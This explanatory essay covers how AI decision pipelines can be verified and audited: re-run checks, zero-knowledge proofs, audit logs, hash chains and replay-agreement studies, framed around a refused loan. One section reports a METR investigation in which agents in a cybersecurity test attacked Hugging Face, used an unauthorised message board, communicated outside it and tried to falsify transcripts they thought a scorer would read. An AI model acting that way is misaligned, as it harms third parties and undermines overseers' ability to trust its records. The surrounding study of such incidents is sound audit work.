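The simplest check is to run the same request again and compare the outputs. EigenAI builds a service around this. Each request fixes the software, GPU type, driver version, decoding settings and seed, and can include a hash of any outside documents. The operator returns the output with a signed receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. For a limited period, anyone can demand a re-run. A committee then repeats the computation on protected hardware, and if at least two-thirds of its members reproduce the operator's output byte for byte, the result stands. Otherwise, the operator loses money it deposited in advance.

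Alves and colleagues write the operator's expected gain from cheating as

$$(1-\pi)\,G - \pi S$$

where π is the chance of a challenge, G is what the operator gains if nobody checks, and S is the deposit it loses. With a gain of 100 and a deposit of 9,900, cheating stops paying once someone checks more than 1% of outputs. This works because honest runs always agree. If they sometimes differed, the committee would punish honest operators or have to let some dishonest ones through.

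Karvonen and colleagues' method is for the more common situation in which honest runs differ slightly. Many serving programs choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's raw score and taking the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here ℓ is the raw score of candidate i, T is the temperature and g is the random number, which the seed determines. A verifier who has the weights and the seed can calculate the same totals and measure the gap between the highest total and the total of the token the provider returned. The gap is zero if the returned token has the highest total. A gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, whereas a gap of 4 suggests that the provider ran something else. The verifier can process the whole finished text at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it.

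In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with trusted runs. It needed only 300 tokens to detect models with weights cut to 4 bits almost perfectly. Detecting compression of only the cached values used in attention took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the trusted runs came from a mix of GPU types, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0 for one of the three models.

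This method can't verify the applicant's reading in isolation, because "3,200" is only a few tokens long. It could check a week of readings together, which might be 160,000 tokens at Westpac's volume. However, the digits on a clean payslip are so predictable that even a degraded model would usually get them right, which leaves less to detect.

The method also requires the weights, so a bank can't use it on a closed model. With an open model, the bank could send test requests at temperature 0, which need no shared seed. But a dishonest provider could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

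Karvonen and colleagues offer a different method for a single short output. The provider records a compressed fingerprint of the model's intermediate values while it runs, and two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. However, a provider could write the text some other way and then pass it through the right model to obtain a valid fingerprint.

Ziling Zhou argues in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a company preprint, that one unverifiable AI agent in a chain prevents end-to-end verification of everything after it. For example, if nobody can check the payslip reader, an exact re-run of the scoring model shows that an input of 3,200 gives a score of 0.58, but not that the named reader produced the 3,200.

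Ziling Zhou also gives a formula for how much passed checks establish. If a provider passes n random checks, the share of outputs that deviate is probably at most

$$\epsilon \leq 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

where α is the accepted risk of being wrong. With α at 5%, five passes give the same 45% limit that Suzuki calculated for five identical runs, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

### Proving that the bank applied one rule to everyone

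All these checks require someone to see the model, the applicant's data or both. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a recurring problem in law, where people often have to disclose a secret to prove something about it. A loan applicant has to hand over personal data to show they qualify. A bank that published its scoring model to show it was fair would reveal a trade secret and help people game the score.

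Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that publishing the code wouldn't be enough to verify a decision. The code used to train a model shows how the model learned, but not the rule it learned. Even if a bank published the whole rule, an applicant could still wonder whether the bank had used it in their case or an employee had singled them out. Kroll and colleagues instead want organisations to prove that they made every decision under an announced set of rules, consistently applied, which they call procedural regularity.

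The proof uses two cryptographic tools, one of which is a commitment. The bank adds a long random string to its policy and publishes the hash of the two together. Nobody can work out the policy from the hash, and the bank can't later claim that it had committed to a different policy. Without the random string, anyone could hash every cut-off from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

The other tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets the bank convince others that a statement about the sealed contents is true without opening the envelope. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract, describes a protocol that combines the two into audit logs that anyone can check. For the loan, it could work like this:

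1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a commitment to the weights of the scoring model, the feature code and the 0.60 cut-off.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment to the applicant's data and the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.
4. The applicant receives the key to their own envelope and checks that it contains their data and the refusal they got.
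5. Anyone can check that every proof refers to the same policy, and a regulator can order the bank to open that one in private.

The applicant would then know that the bank had chosen its weights and cut-off before seeing the application and had used the same ones for every applicant, so no employee could have quietly moved the cut-off for a friend or for someone they disliked. The applicant wouldn't have to trust the bank's word, its logs or its auditor, and wouldn't see anyone else's finances.

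This is the best argument for determinism as a route to accountability. The proof is meant to show that the policy turns these data into this decision, which is only definitely true or false if the policy gives one output for each input. The policy can still involve chance, as long as the random numbers are treated as inputs. Kroll and colleagues apply their tools to the US diversity visa lottery, where an applicant needs to know that the draw was random and that no official picked the winners. The draw can be checked if the source of the random numbers is fixed in advance in a way the organiser can't influence.

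Proofs can also cover some of the rule's content. Kroll and colleagues say that a lender could prove that its system ignores race. A blog post about the same project, *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), suggests that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold whatever the input. The bank might prove, for instance, that a higher income never lowers anyone's score. Kroll and colleagues stress that designers have to plan for such proofs from the start, because the tools available while building a system are much more powerful than any that can be added later.

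Researchers have proposed similar schemes for government surveillance, where the secrecy is greater. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove in zero knowledge that their conduct is consistent. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* adds records that nobody can back-date. The bank's scheme needs these too, because otherwise the bank could write its policy after a complaint arrived and back-date the commitment.

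The full scheme is currently too slow for the payslip reader. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a language model with 7 billion weights, so proving a five-token reading would take nearly four hours. Training is even harder to prove. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes standard methods as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for training, and presents a combination of techniques that requires less. The scoring model and the cut-off involve far less computation, so the bank could more plausibly prove those stages and check the reader by sampling.

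Kroll and colleagues are explicit that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that showing a procedure is well justified is a separate task. A bank could commit in advance to declining everyone born on a Tuesday, apply that policy to every applicant and publish a complete proof that it had done so. It could do the same with a cut-off of 0.60 that someone chose because it was a round number.

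Proving that the model ignores race doesn't remove this problem. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code, so constraints set in advance can't guarantee its absence. If the bank's past managers lent to people from one neighbourhood only on harsh terms, more of those borrowers may have defaulted. A model trained on those loan records could then give the next applicant from there a lower score without using race.

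The proof also takes the committed data as given. If the payslip shows 3,280 but the committed income is 3,200, the bank can still correctly prove that an income of 3,200 leads to a score of 0.58 and a refusal.

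## Traceability: what a log of intermediate steps can establish

Catching a misread payslip depends on traceability, because someone has to retrieve from the records both the payslip and the income that the document reader returned. Tracing a decision involves a run, a log and an account. The run is everything that happened when the pipeline processed the application, the log is what the software recorded of the run, and the account is what a person later writes from the log, such as the engineer's reply to the applicant's complaint. The log can omit part of the run, and the person writing the account can misread the log.

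Suppose the payslip reader first returned 3,280, but took longer than the ten-second limit, so the software discarded that answer and asked again. The second answer was 3,200. If the software logs only the answers it uses, the log contains only the second reading. The engineer then tells the applicant that the system read the payslip once and found an income of 3,200. This matches the log but is false, because the log's capture fidelity is too low to include the discarded reading.

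### A log entry for the refusal

A fairly thorough entry for the refusal might look like this.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Application and time | No. 48213, 14 September, 10:42:07 |
| Payslip | Hash of the image, with a copy in the archive |
| Payslip reader | Model version, instructions v12, temperature 0, seed 7 |
| Income returned | 3,200 |
| Feature code | Version 5.3; repayment is 0.25 of income |
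| Scoring model | Hash of the weights |
| Score | 0.58 |
| Rule | Credit policy 9: decline below 0.60 |
| Policy approved by | Head of retail credit, 3 March |
| Outcome | Decline; letter sent 10:42:09 |

The entry identifies which models ran, provided the recorded versions are accurate. It also shows that the bank applied its stated rule to this applicant, since 0.58 is below 0.60. To find out whether the bank treated the other applicants the same way, a regulator would need their entries.

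The entry shows that the applicant was refused because the score fell below the cut-off, but not why the score was 0.58 or what would have raised it. It can't show that the refusal was right either, though someone can use the archived payslip to check one of the inputs. The entry records who approved the cut-off but not who chose the payslip reader, and being named in a log doesn't oblige anyone to answer for the decision.

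### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a system's records must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They are concerned with AI agents, which are language models that act through other software, for instance by querying databases or sending emails. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is what protects the record from tampering. Each part requires its own condition.

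A log must record enough about each action to reconstruct it. An entry showing that the pipeline queried a credit bureau is not enough if it omits the query and the response. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions. The loan run had six actions: two payslip readings, the features, the score, the decision and the letter. A log with five of them has 83% coverage. If reconstructing an action requires its input, output, version and time, and the log keeps only the version and time, it has half the necessary fields, but nobody can recover the income or the score from it.

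The log must also cover the context, including retries, fallbacks and approvals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or found a way around the check. The discarded payslip reading leaves a similar gap. If the log has no entry for a retry, an auditor can't tell whether no retry happened or nobody recorded it. Software could help by marking the start and end of every phase, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

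The third condition is that an auditor can check the policy from the record. The paper considers only rules that a machine can check, and allows three results: comply, violate or undecidable. Suppose the bank requires an employee to check the income whenever the reader has run more than once. Checking compliance requires the number of readings. In the paper's notation, policy π requires a set of fields $F_\pi$, and $S_\pi$ is the set of steps whose records could help decide it. The fields recoverable for step $s_i$ from log L are $\hat F(s_i; L)$. If some required field f is missing from the records of all those steps, the policy is undecidable:

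$$f \in F_\pi \ \text{and}\ f \notin \hat F(s_i; L)\ \text{for every}\ s_i \in S_\pi \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(L) = \bot$$

By definition, a policy is decidable only if the fields recovered from all the relevant steps together include every field it requires. If a required field is missing from every step, it is also missing from the combined set, so the policy is not decidable. The bank could therefore log ten million other events and still be unable to show whether it had followed its rule about repeated readings.

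An auditor can sometimes manage with less than this definition requires. If the rule said that an employee must check the income within an hour, and the log showed that nobody checked it, the auditor could find a violation without knowing any times. In practice, the proposition still means that the bank has to decide, before it designs the log, which rules it will want to check, because it can't recover a field that every old entry omitted and that left no other trace.

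The fourth condition is attribution. Actions often pass through several components, and the log may record only the last. If the log entry for the refusal letter lists the sender as "letter-service", an auditor can't use it to identify the person who approved the cut-off or the company that supplied the payslip reader. The final condition is integrity, because someone who can edit the log can fake evidence that the other conditions are met.

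Nian and colleagues use "accountability" to mean an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility from such a record. This is narrower than the sense in which someone has to justify the decision and may face consequences. For example, a bank's log could meet all five conditions even if the bank ignored every complaint.

### How far existing systems meet the conditions

The evidence in *Auditable Agents* comes from three tools that its authors helped build. One, a code scanner, reported 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects. In 64% of these problems, an agent's tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. These figures don't measure log quality. *Auditable Agents* argues that a project with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The scanner's raw counts can also mislead.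 A later version reported 680 findings in an AI assistant called OpenClaw, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

Good logging need not add much delay. One tool intercepts each action before it happens, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record. Across 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The tool blocked all 48 attacks prepared for the test and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Its records identify the component that acted, but not the full chain of requests that led to the action.

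The remaining tool is for cases where the log is missing. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the right key can identify which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. After the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, a measure of attribution by agent was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though the alternatives they tested reached at most 4.2%. The tool needs surviving text, so it couldn't recover a payslip reading that the software had thrown away.

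Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system. They also don't say how much coverage is enough. Their method doesn't apply to rules that require interpretation, such as one requiring a bank to treat applicants fairly.

### Joining technical records to approvals

In many organisations, the approval of the cut-off would be in an email thread, separate from the technical records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one chronological log for both. Software adds an event whenever a team trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures a model. People add events when they approve something, waive a control or attest to a fact, for instance that a licence permits the intended use. Each human entry gives the person's reasons, the models or deployments it covers and any conditions. Both kinds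 of entry use the same identifiers, so an auditor can search them together.

Suppose the bank raised its cut-off from 0.55 to 0.60 on 1 March and the head of retail credit approved the change on 3 March. The configuration record and the signed approval would each look normal alone, but comparing their dates would show that the bank used an unapproved cut-off for two days. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk uses could require an approval event before any deployment event, which would let software catch this.

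The paper's example is a bank chatbot that recommends a mortgage the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. Investigators could use the joined log to find which version was live, what instructions it had, when the affected group of customers got access, and who approved the rollout. They would still have to study other records and interview staff to learn why the chatbot gave bad advice. In the paper's words, audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation".

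The proposal includes a small open-source library, which shows that the joining is technically easy. The library can't ensure that managers enter their real reasons, or that those reasons are good. Nian and colleagues also object that the trail covers a model from training to monitoring but doesn't define events for an agent's retries, tool calls and handovers. The bank would need records of both the model's history and the agent's steps to find the unapproved cut-off and the discarded reading.

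### What a hash chain protects

Nian and colleagues rate protection against tampering on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. Level 1 prevents deletion and reordering, level 2 links the entries by their hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can verify without relying on the bank's system.

A toy hash function shows how the links work. It adds the previous hash to the number in the entry, multiplies the sum by 7, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 000, and the entries record the score and cut-off in hundredths.

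| Entry | Number | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3200 | 000 | 400 |
| Score | 58 | 400 | 206 |
| Cut-off | 60 | 206 | 862 |

Suppose someone later changes the score to 61, so that the refusal appears to violate the bank's rule. The score entry's hash is now (400 + 61) × 7 = 3227, which shortens to 227. The cut-off entry still has 206 as its previous hash, so the two no longer match. A real hash function works on the whole entry and makes it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same hash.

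Someone who controls the whole log can repair the broken link by recalculating the cut-off entry's hash, which becomes 009. The bank can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outsider every night. If the outsider received 862, a chain that ends in 009 is evidence of tampering. The outside copy also reveals when someone has deleted entries from the end, which the log alone would not show because the remaining income and score entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring the log with an external timestamping service for extra protection.

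None of this reveals the discarded reading of 3,280. The software never wrote an entry for it, so all the links match, and so does the outsider's copy. The chain also protects an entry that was false from the start. Similarly, signing an old log doesn't show whether it was changed before the signing. A separate record might expose the missing reading. For example, if the provider of the payslip reader charges per call, its invoice would list two calls where the bank's log has one.

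### Finding the evidence again

A complete log is of little use to an auditor who can't find the right items in it. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested this with QuantHarness, a system in which language-model agents turn a written request into a trading strategy. The system saves its interpretation of the request, the data it chose, the code, the test reports and an automated reviewer's decision.

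The experiment used 44 run records from 30 tasks. In 28 of the records, the researchers had replaced the strategy's code after the reviewer approved it. The system caught the replacement in 14 of these records and accepted it in the other 14, where the relevant check was switched off. A language model acting as auditor then had to find specified pieces of evidence in three versions of each record.

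| What the auditor could see | Evidence located exactly | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files labelled by role and linked | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, numbered and unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

A replay here meant testing the approved code again and checking whether the system was allowed to accept the final version. A replay could start only if the auditor had found every input it needed. It reused the reviewer's saved decision instead of running the reviewing model again, so 44 successful replays don't show that the model would make the same decision twice. This is like the bank reapplying its cut-off to the recorded 0.58 and getting another refusal.

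The result for the unorganised files probably exaggerates the value of organisation. The auditor had twelve lookups per record and needed over twenty different items for the audit and replay together. Only the organised version came with a tool that could fetch several items in one lookup. With more lookups, an auditor might have found everything in the unorganised version, which had the same files, but not in the version with only the final files, which lacked the intermediate evidence. Mao and colleagues still identify a real risk for the bank, whose auditors also have limited time. The bank could keep every payslip, score and approval and still be unable to assemble the ones for application 48213 when a regulator asks.

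### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash largely from recorded data.

The car's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her throughout but didn't correctly predict her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, with 1.2 seconds left, its braking system could no longer handle the situation. Uber had designed the system to rely on the human operator at that point, and not to use emergency braking if it would only make a crash less severe.

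Video from inside the car showed that the operator looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television program. The investigators could therefore compare the system's log with records from other sources.

The classifications helped locate faults in the design. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, the system reset its tracking whenever the classification changed, so it failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive adds that, because she was not at a crosswalk, the system didn't predict that she would cross. Engineers can identify and change rules like these. From the log alone, investigators could see that the car didn't brake hard, but they would need to know the design to learn that Uber had intended this.

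The list of classifications shows that the software switched from one label to another, but not which features of the sensor data caused the change. If the classifier was a learned component, finding out would require the sensor data, the weights and experiments on both. The design faults are clear without knowing this. A system that keeps a pedestrian's movement history when the label changes can still predict her path, even if the classifier is unreliable. Similarly, if the bank logged both 3,280 and 3,200, it could send conflicting readings to an employee without knowing why the model gave two answers.

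Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. An outsider with the original sensor data could test Uber's claim by running the new software on that data. A successful test would show that the new version handles this situation, but not why the old one gave three different classifications.

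The NTSB also found problems with how Uber supervised its operators. The company had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Its records of past trips could have revealed inattentive operators, but it rarely reviewed them.

### Inferring purpose from a very large log

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to reconstruct what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

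The investigators worked mainly from over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They matched messages to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of a run, so the investigators estimated when each action took place and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

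Having two sources also let them estimate what was missing. They took a random sample of 100 messages, looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one, and concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The bank could similarly measure how complete its log is by comparing it with the provider's invoices. The method can't count events that neither source recorded, and some agents also communicated outside the board.

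Some of the transcripts were also unreliable. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would read their transcripts, and many tried to find ways to falsify them. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries it found were small trials and easy to spot. It found no agent that had successfully altered a transcript afterwards, but couldn't rule this out.

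METR's investigators couldn't read this much text. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and many were several times longer. METR therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided free. One of these agents missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that its own agents had misled it.

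METR is suitably cautious about the attack's purpose, writing that it "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scoring system worked rather than to steal the answers. The log supports this kind of inference because the agents discussed their plans with each other and wrote out their reasoning. A payslip reader that returns only "3,200" leaves no such record. The inference also assumes that the written reasoning reflects what drove the agents' behaviour, which would have to be established separately.

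Even a correct account of the agents' purpose wouldn't explain how they came to have it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR treats this as a matter for a separate investigation into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators couldn't determine that from the records of the attack without records of the training.

### Privacy, storage and retention

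The most useful log for an auditor is also the most intrusive. A logged payslip, for example, shows where someone works and what they earn, and often includes a tax number. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with laws such as the EU's GDPR, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, but they don't offer a way to resolve the conflict.

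Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with references to fuller records that fewer people can open. The log can also record each time someone exports evidence from it. If a supplier won't share its records, it can give the bank a signed reference to them, along with a few harmless details such as the model version. A plain hash wouldn't protect incomes because they are too easy to guess, so the bank would have to add a secret random string to each one before hashing it, as it would when sealing its policy.

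Storage is a smaller problem for a system like Westpac's. If each payslip image takes up half a megabyte, the bank's 32,000 payslips a week would come to 16 gigabytes, or about 830 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even the transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation are much easier to store than to read.

Retention is harder to settle because the bank needs the payslip for as long as the applicant might challenge the refusal, but a thief or a curious employee has more time to find it each year it is kept. The law sets some limits. A hash chain complicates deletion because removing an old entry breaks the link after it. The bank can avoid this by keeping personal data outside the chain and putting only the protected hashes inside. When the retention period ends, it deletes the payslip, the recorded income and the random string. The chain remains valid, but nobody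 can check whether the payslip showed 3,200 or 3,280.

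## What repeated agreement leaves open

Suppose the bank has solved the problems described so far. It runs the payslip reader itself in a batch-invariant mode, it has kept the weights and the payslip, and its log is complete. The engineer re-runs application 48213 a hundred times, and every run produces an income of 3,200, a score of 0.58 and a refusal. Step 4 of the argument works only if those results give some reason to think the refusal was justified.

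Matching results from a hundred runs of a deterministic pipeline give almost no more evidence about an applicant than a single run. Repeating a measurement helps when its errors vary between attempts, because the errors then partly cancel out. A deterministic pipeline makes the same error in every run, so later runs add no new information about the applicant. The matching results are good evidence about the pipeline itself, because they suggest that nothing undeclared is affecting it.

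When people call a system consistent, they tend to conflate four properties, one of which is repeatability. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

| Property | What it means | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same application gives the same output | The reader returns "3,200" on some runs and "3200.00" on others |
| Correctness | The output is right | The reader's instructions ask for pay after tax, but the scoring model needs pay before tax, so every income is too low |
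| Stability | A change that shouldn't matter doesn't alter the output | The reader always gets this image right, but would misread a slightly tilted photograph of the same payslip |
| Non-arbitrariness | The output doesn't depend on a choice that nobody had a reason to make | The bank refuses someone who would indeed have defaulted, but another random seed in training would have led to approval |

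### The same decision by different routes

Khatchadourian, whose earlier paper with Franco recommended temperature 0 and fixed seeds, has since studied how much an AI agent's runs can differ even when they reach the same decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), which runs an agent several times on the same case and compares the records at different levels of detail. The coarsest comparison covers only the final decision. A finer one covers the agent's path, meaning the software tools it called, in order. The finest also includes what the agent sent to each tool and what came back.

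Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, scores each case with a simple ratio:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of runs with the most common result}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

If three runs all end in "escalate" but each takes a different path, decision agreement is 1 and path agreement is 1/3.

In one study, agents built on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 invented cases three times in July 2026. Half the cases were alerts about suspicious transactions, which the agent had to dismiss, investigate or escalate. The others were faults in financial data, which it had to fix, escalate or quarantine. If any run of a case had an invalid record, the study dropped all three, which left 570 of the 600 runs.

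| What the study compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, agreement can't fall below 33%, so 45% is fairly close to the minimum. Even where all three decisions matched, the full paths differed in about two-thirds of cases.

Some of this variation is harmless and some may not be. In one data case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. In the first run, its search for earlier fixes found nothing. In the other two, it used a slightly different search term and found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. An auditor who asked what evidence lay behind the decision would get a different answer depending on the run. But Sonnet also worded its reason for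 escalating differently each time, and the strict comparison counts that as a different path too.

A model can also call the same tools in the same order every time and still change its decision, as GPT-OSS 20B did in three of the compliance cases in the earlier records.

Decision agreement is easier to reach with only three possible decisions, and easier still if an agent gives nearly every case the same one. In the older records for Claude Sonnet 4, "quarantine" was the most common decision in 49 of the 50 data cases, although the cases called for a mix of decisions. When the software that collected those runs couldn't find a valid decision in the output, it recorded "quarantine" without noting the substitution. Some of the agreement in those records could therefore come from the software rather than the model. The July study instead treated unreadable decisions as invalid.

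Averages can also hide disagreement. An older model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored exactly 99.625% for both decisions and paths, but the two did not always change together. In one case the decisions matched but the path changed, and in another the reverse happened, which left the two averages equal.

Khatchadourian acknowledges limits to the July results. No independent expert judged whether the decisions were correct or whether the different ways of reaching them would have mattered financially. One of the four combinations of model and task had 44 usable cases, below the planned minimum of 45. The results show that matching decisions can hide differences in how they were reached, but they don't establish how often this would happen in a real bank.

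### How many runs it takes to see a difference

Suppose a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, independently in each run. The chance that k runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

Khatchadourian uses this formula to show that the chance of perfect agreement is 73% with three runs and about 43% with eight, because the same system has more opportunities to differ over eight runs. An engineer who tried such a payslip reader three times would usually see no disagreement, and would need 29 runs to bring the chance of missing the variation below 5%.

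Comparisons of consistency between systems can mislead when the systems had different numbers of runs. In the older records, models on local machines had eight runs per case and hosted models had three, so the hosted models had fewer chances to produce differing outputs.

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh draw, so it doesn't apply to repeats on an idle server, where nothing varies.

### Agreement between incomplete records

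Measured agreement also depends on what the records contain. In September 2026, Khatchadourian ran two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, on eight invented bookkeeping problems, three times each. All 48 runs agreed perfectly with their repeats, in both decisions and full paths. Khatchadourian then removed the first tool call of each run from one copy of the records and every tool call from another. Agreement was still perfect in both copies, because the same calls were missing from every repeat.

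Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from records to test whether different checks would catch the deletions. A format check caught none of the altered records. A check for the tools each problem required caught only half of them, because the other half came from problems the models could solve without tools. Comparing each record with a second one, which the software made as each call finished, caught every deletion, but both records came from the same process, so a fault in that process could affect them equally. Because the deletions were deliberate, the test doesn't show how often real logs lose calls.

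In the same way, a hundred logs that all omit the bank's discarded reading of 3,280 would agree with each other.

One of the results was also wrong before anyone altered the records. The rule required the agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. In all three runs, Granite found a difference of 2,000 cents but chose to investigate instead. As Khatchadourian puts it, "a constant wrong answer has perfect agreement". In a separate banking test, the more repeatable of two automated checks matched the stated rules less often.

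### Data leakage

The bank's evidence for its scoring model is probably a test in which it trained the model on some past loans and counted its correct predictions about others. Such a test can give the same impressive result every time and still be wrong because of data leakage. Leakage is a false link between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how someone collected, sampled or prepared the data. It usually makes a model look more accurate than it will be in use.

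Suppose the bank's loan records include the number of times its collections department phoned each borrower. The department only phones people who have missed a payment, so a model given this number can predict past defaults almost perfectly. The number is always zero for a new applicant, and the model has learned much less than its test accuracy suggested. An auditor who re-ran the test with the bank's code and data would get exactly the same accuracy.

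Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. They call getting the same numbers from the same code and data "computational reproducibility", a narrower property. Drawing on earlier reviews, they found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They treat this as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the text of the papers, where errors in the code can be invisible.

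They describe eight types of leakage. Four involve poor separation between training and test data, for example when the same loan appears in both. The fifth is the use of an input that the model shouldn't have, such as the collections calls. One medical study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. The other three occur when the test cases differ from the cases the model is meant for, perhaps because they are older than the training data or come from an unrepresentative group.

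Lenders have particular trouble getting a representative group to test on. The bank can learn whether someone repays only by lending to them, so its test data leave out the people it refused. It may also never find out whether refusing this applicant was right.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading journals claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression. Every such paper they reviewed had leakage, and once they corrected it, the complex models did no better in any way that mattered. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, their 2022 preprint, traces the errors. One team had filled gaps in the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. Two others wrongly reused a dataset with the gaps already filled. A fourth used proxies for the outcome as inputs.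 Reusing a dataset exactly normally helps reproducibility, but it also passes on any mistake made in preparing the data.

Lenders gave up the readability of logistic regression for greater accuracy, but leakage can make that gain look real when it isn't. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions to justify a claim that their result is free of leakage. A business can also test its model on a limited number of live cases, although a bank might wait years to see which borrowers repay.

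### Small changes to the input

Two applicants with the same finances will never send the same file, because their payslips differ in name, layout and image quality. Whether the bank treats them alike therefore depends largely on how its models respond to differences that shouldn't matter.

*SPENCE* (2026) studies how language models turn English questions into database queries. The experiment reworded questions from four standard test sets and ranked the new versions by how much they differed from the original. It used two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy fell as the wording changed more, even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable token, and the trend was the same at temperature 1.

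The drop in performance on reworded questions may overstate the problem for payslips. *SPENCE* treats the drop as a sign that the models had seen the original questions in training. If they had, part of the drop comes from removing wording they had memorised. In addition, a language model reworded the questions and may not have kept the exact meaning of every one.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) looks for a cause inside the model. A language model turns a prompt into lists of internal values, and one might expect prompts with the same meaning to produce values that lie close together. The analysis found no such clustering in any layer. If h and h′ are the internal values for two prompts, the change in the log probability p of an answer is approximately

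$$\log p(h') - \log p(h) \approx \nabla \log p(h) \cdot (h' - h)$$

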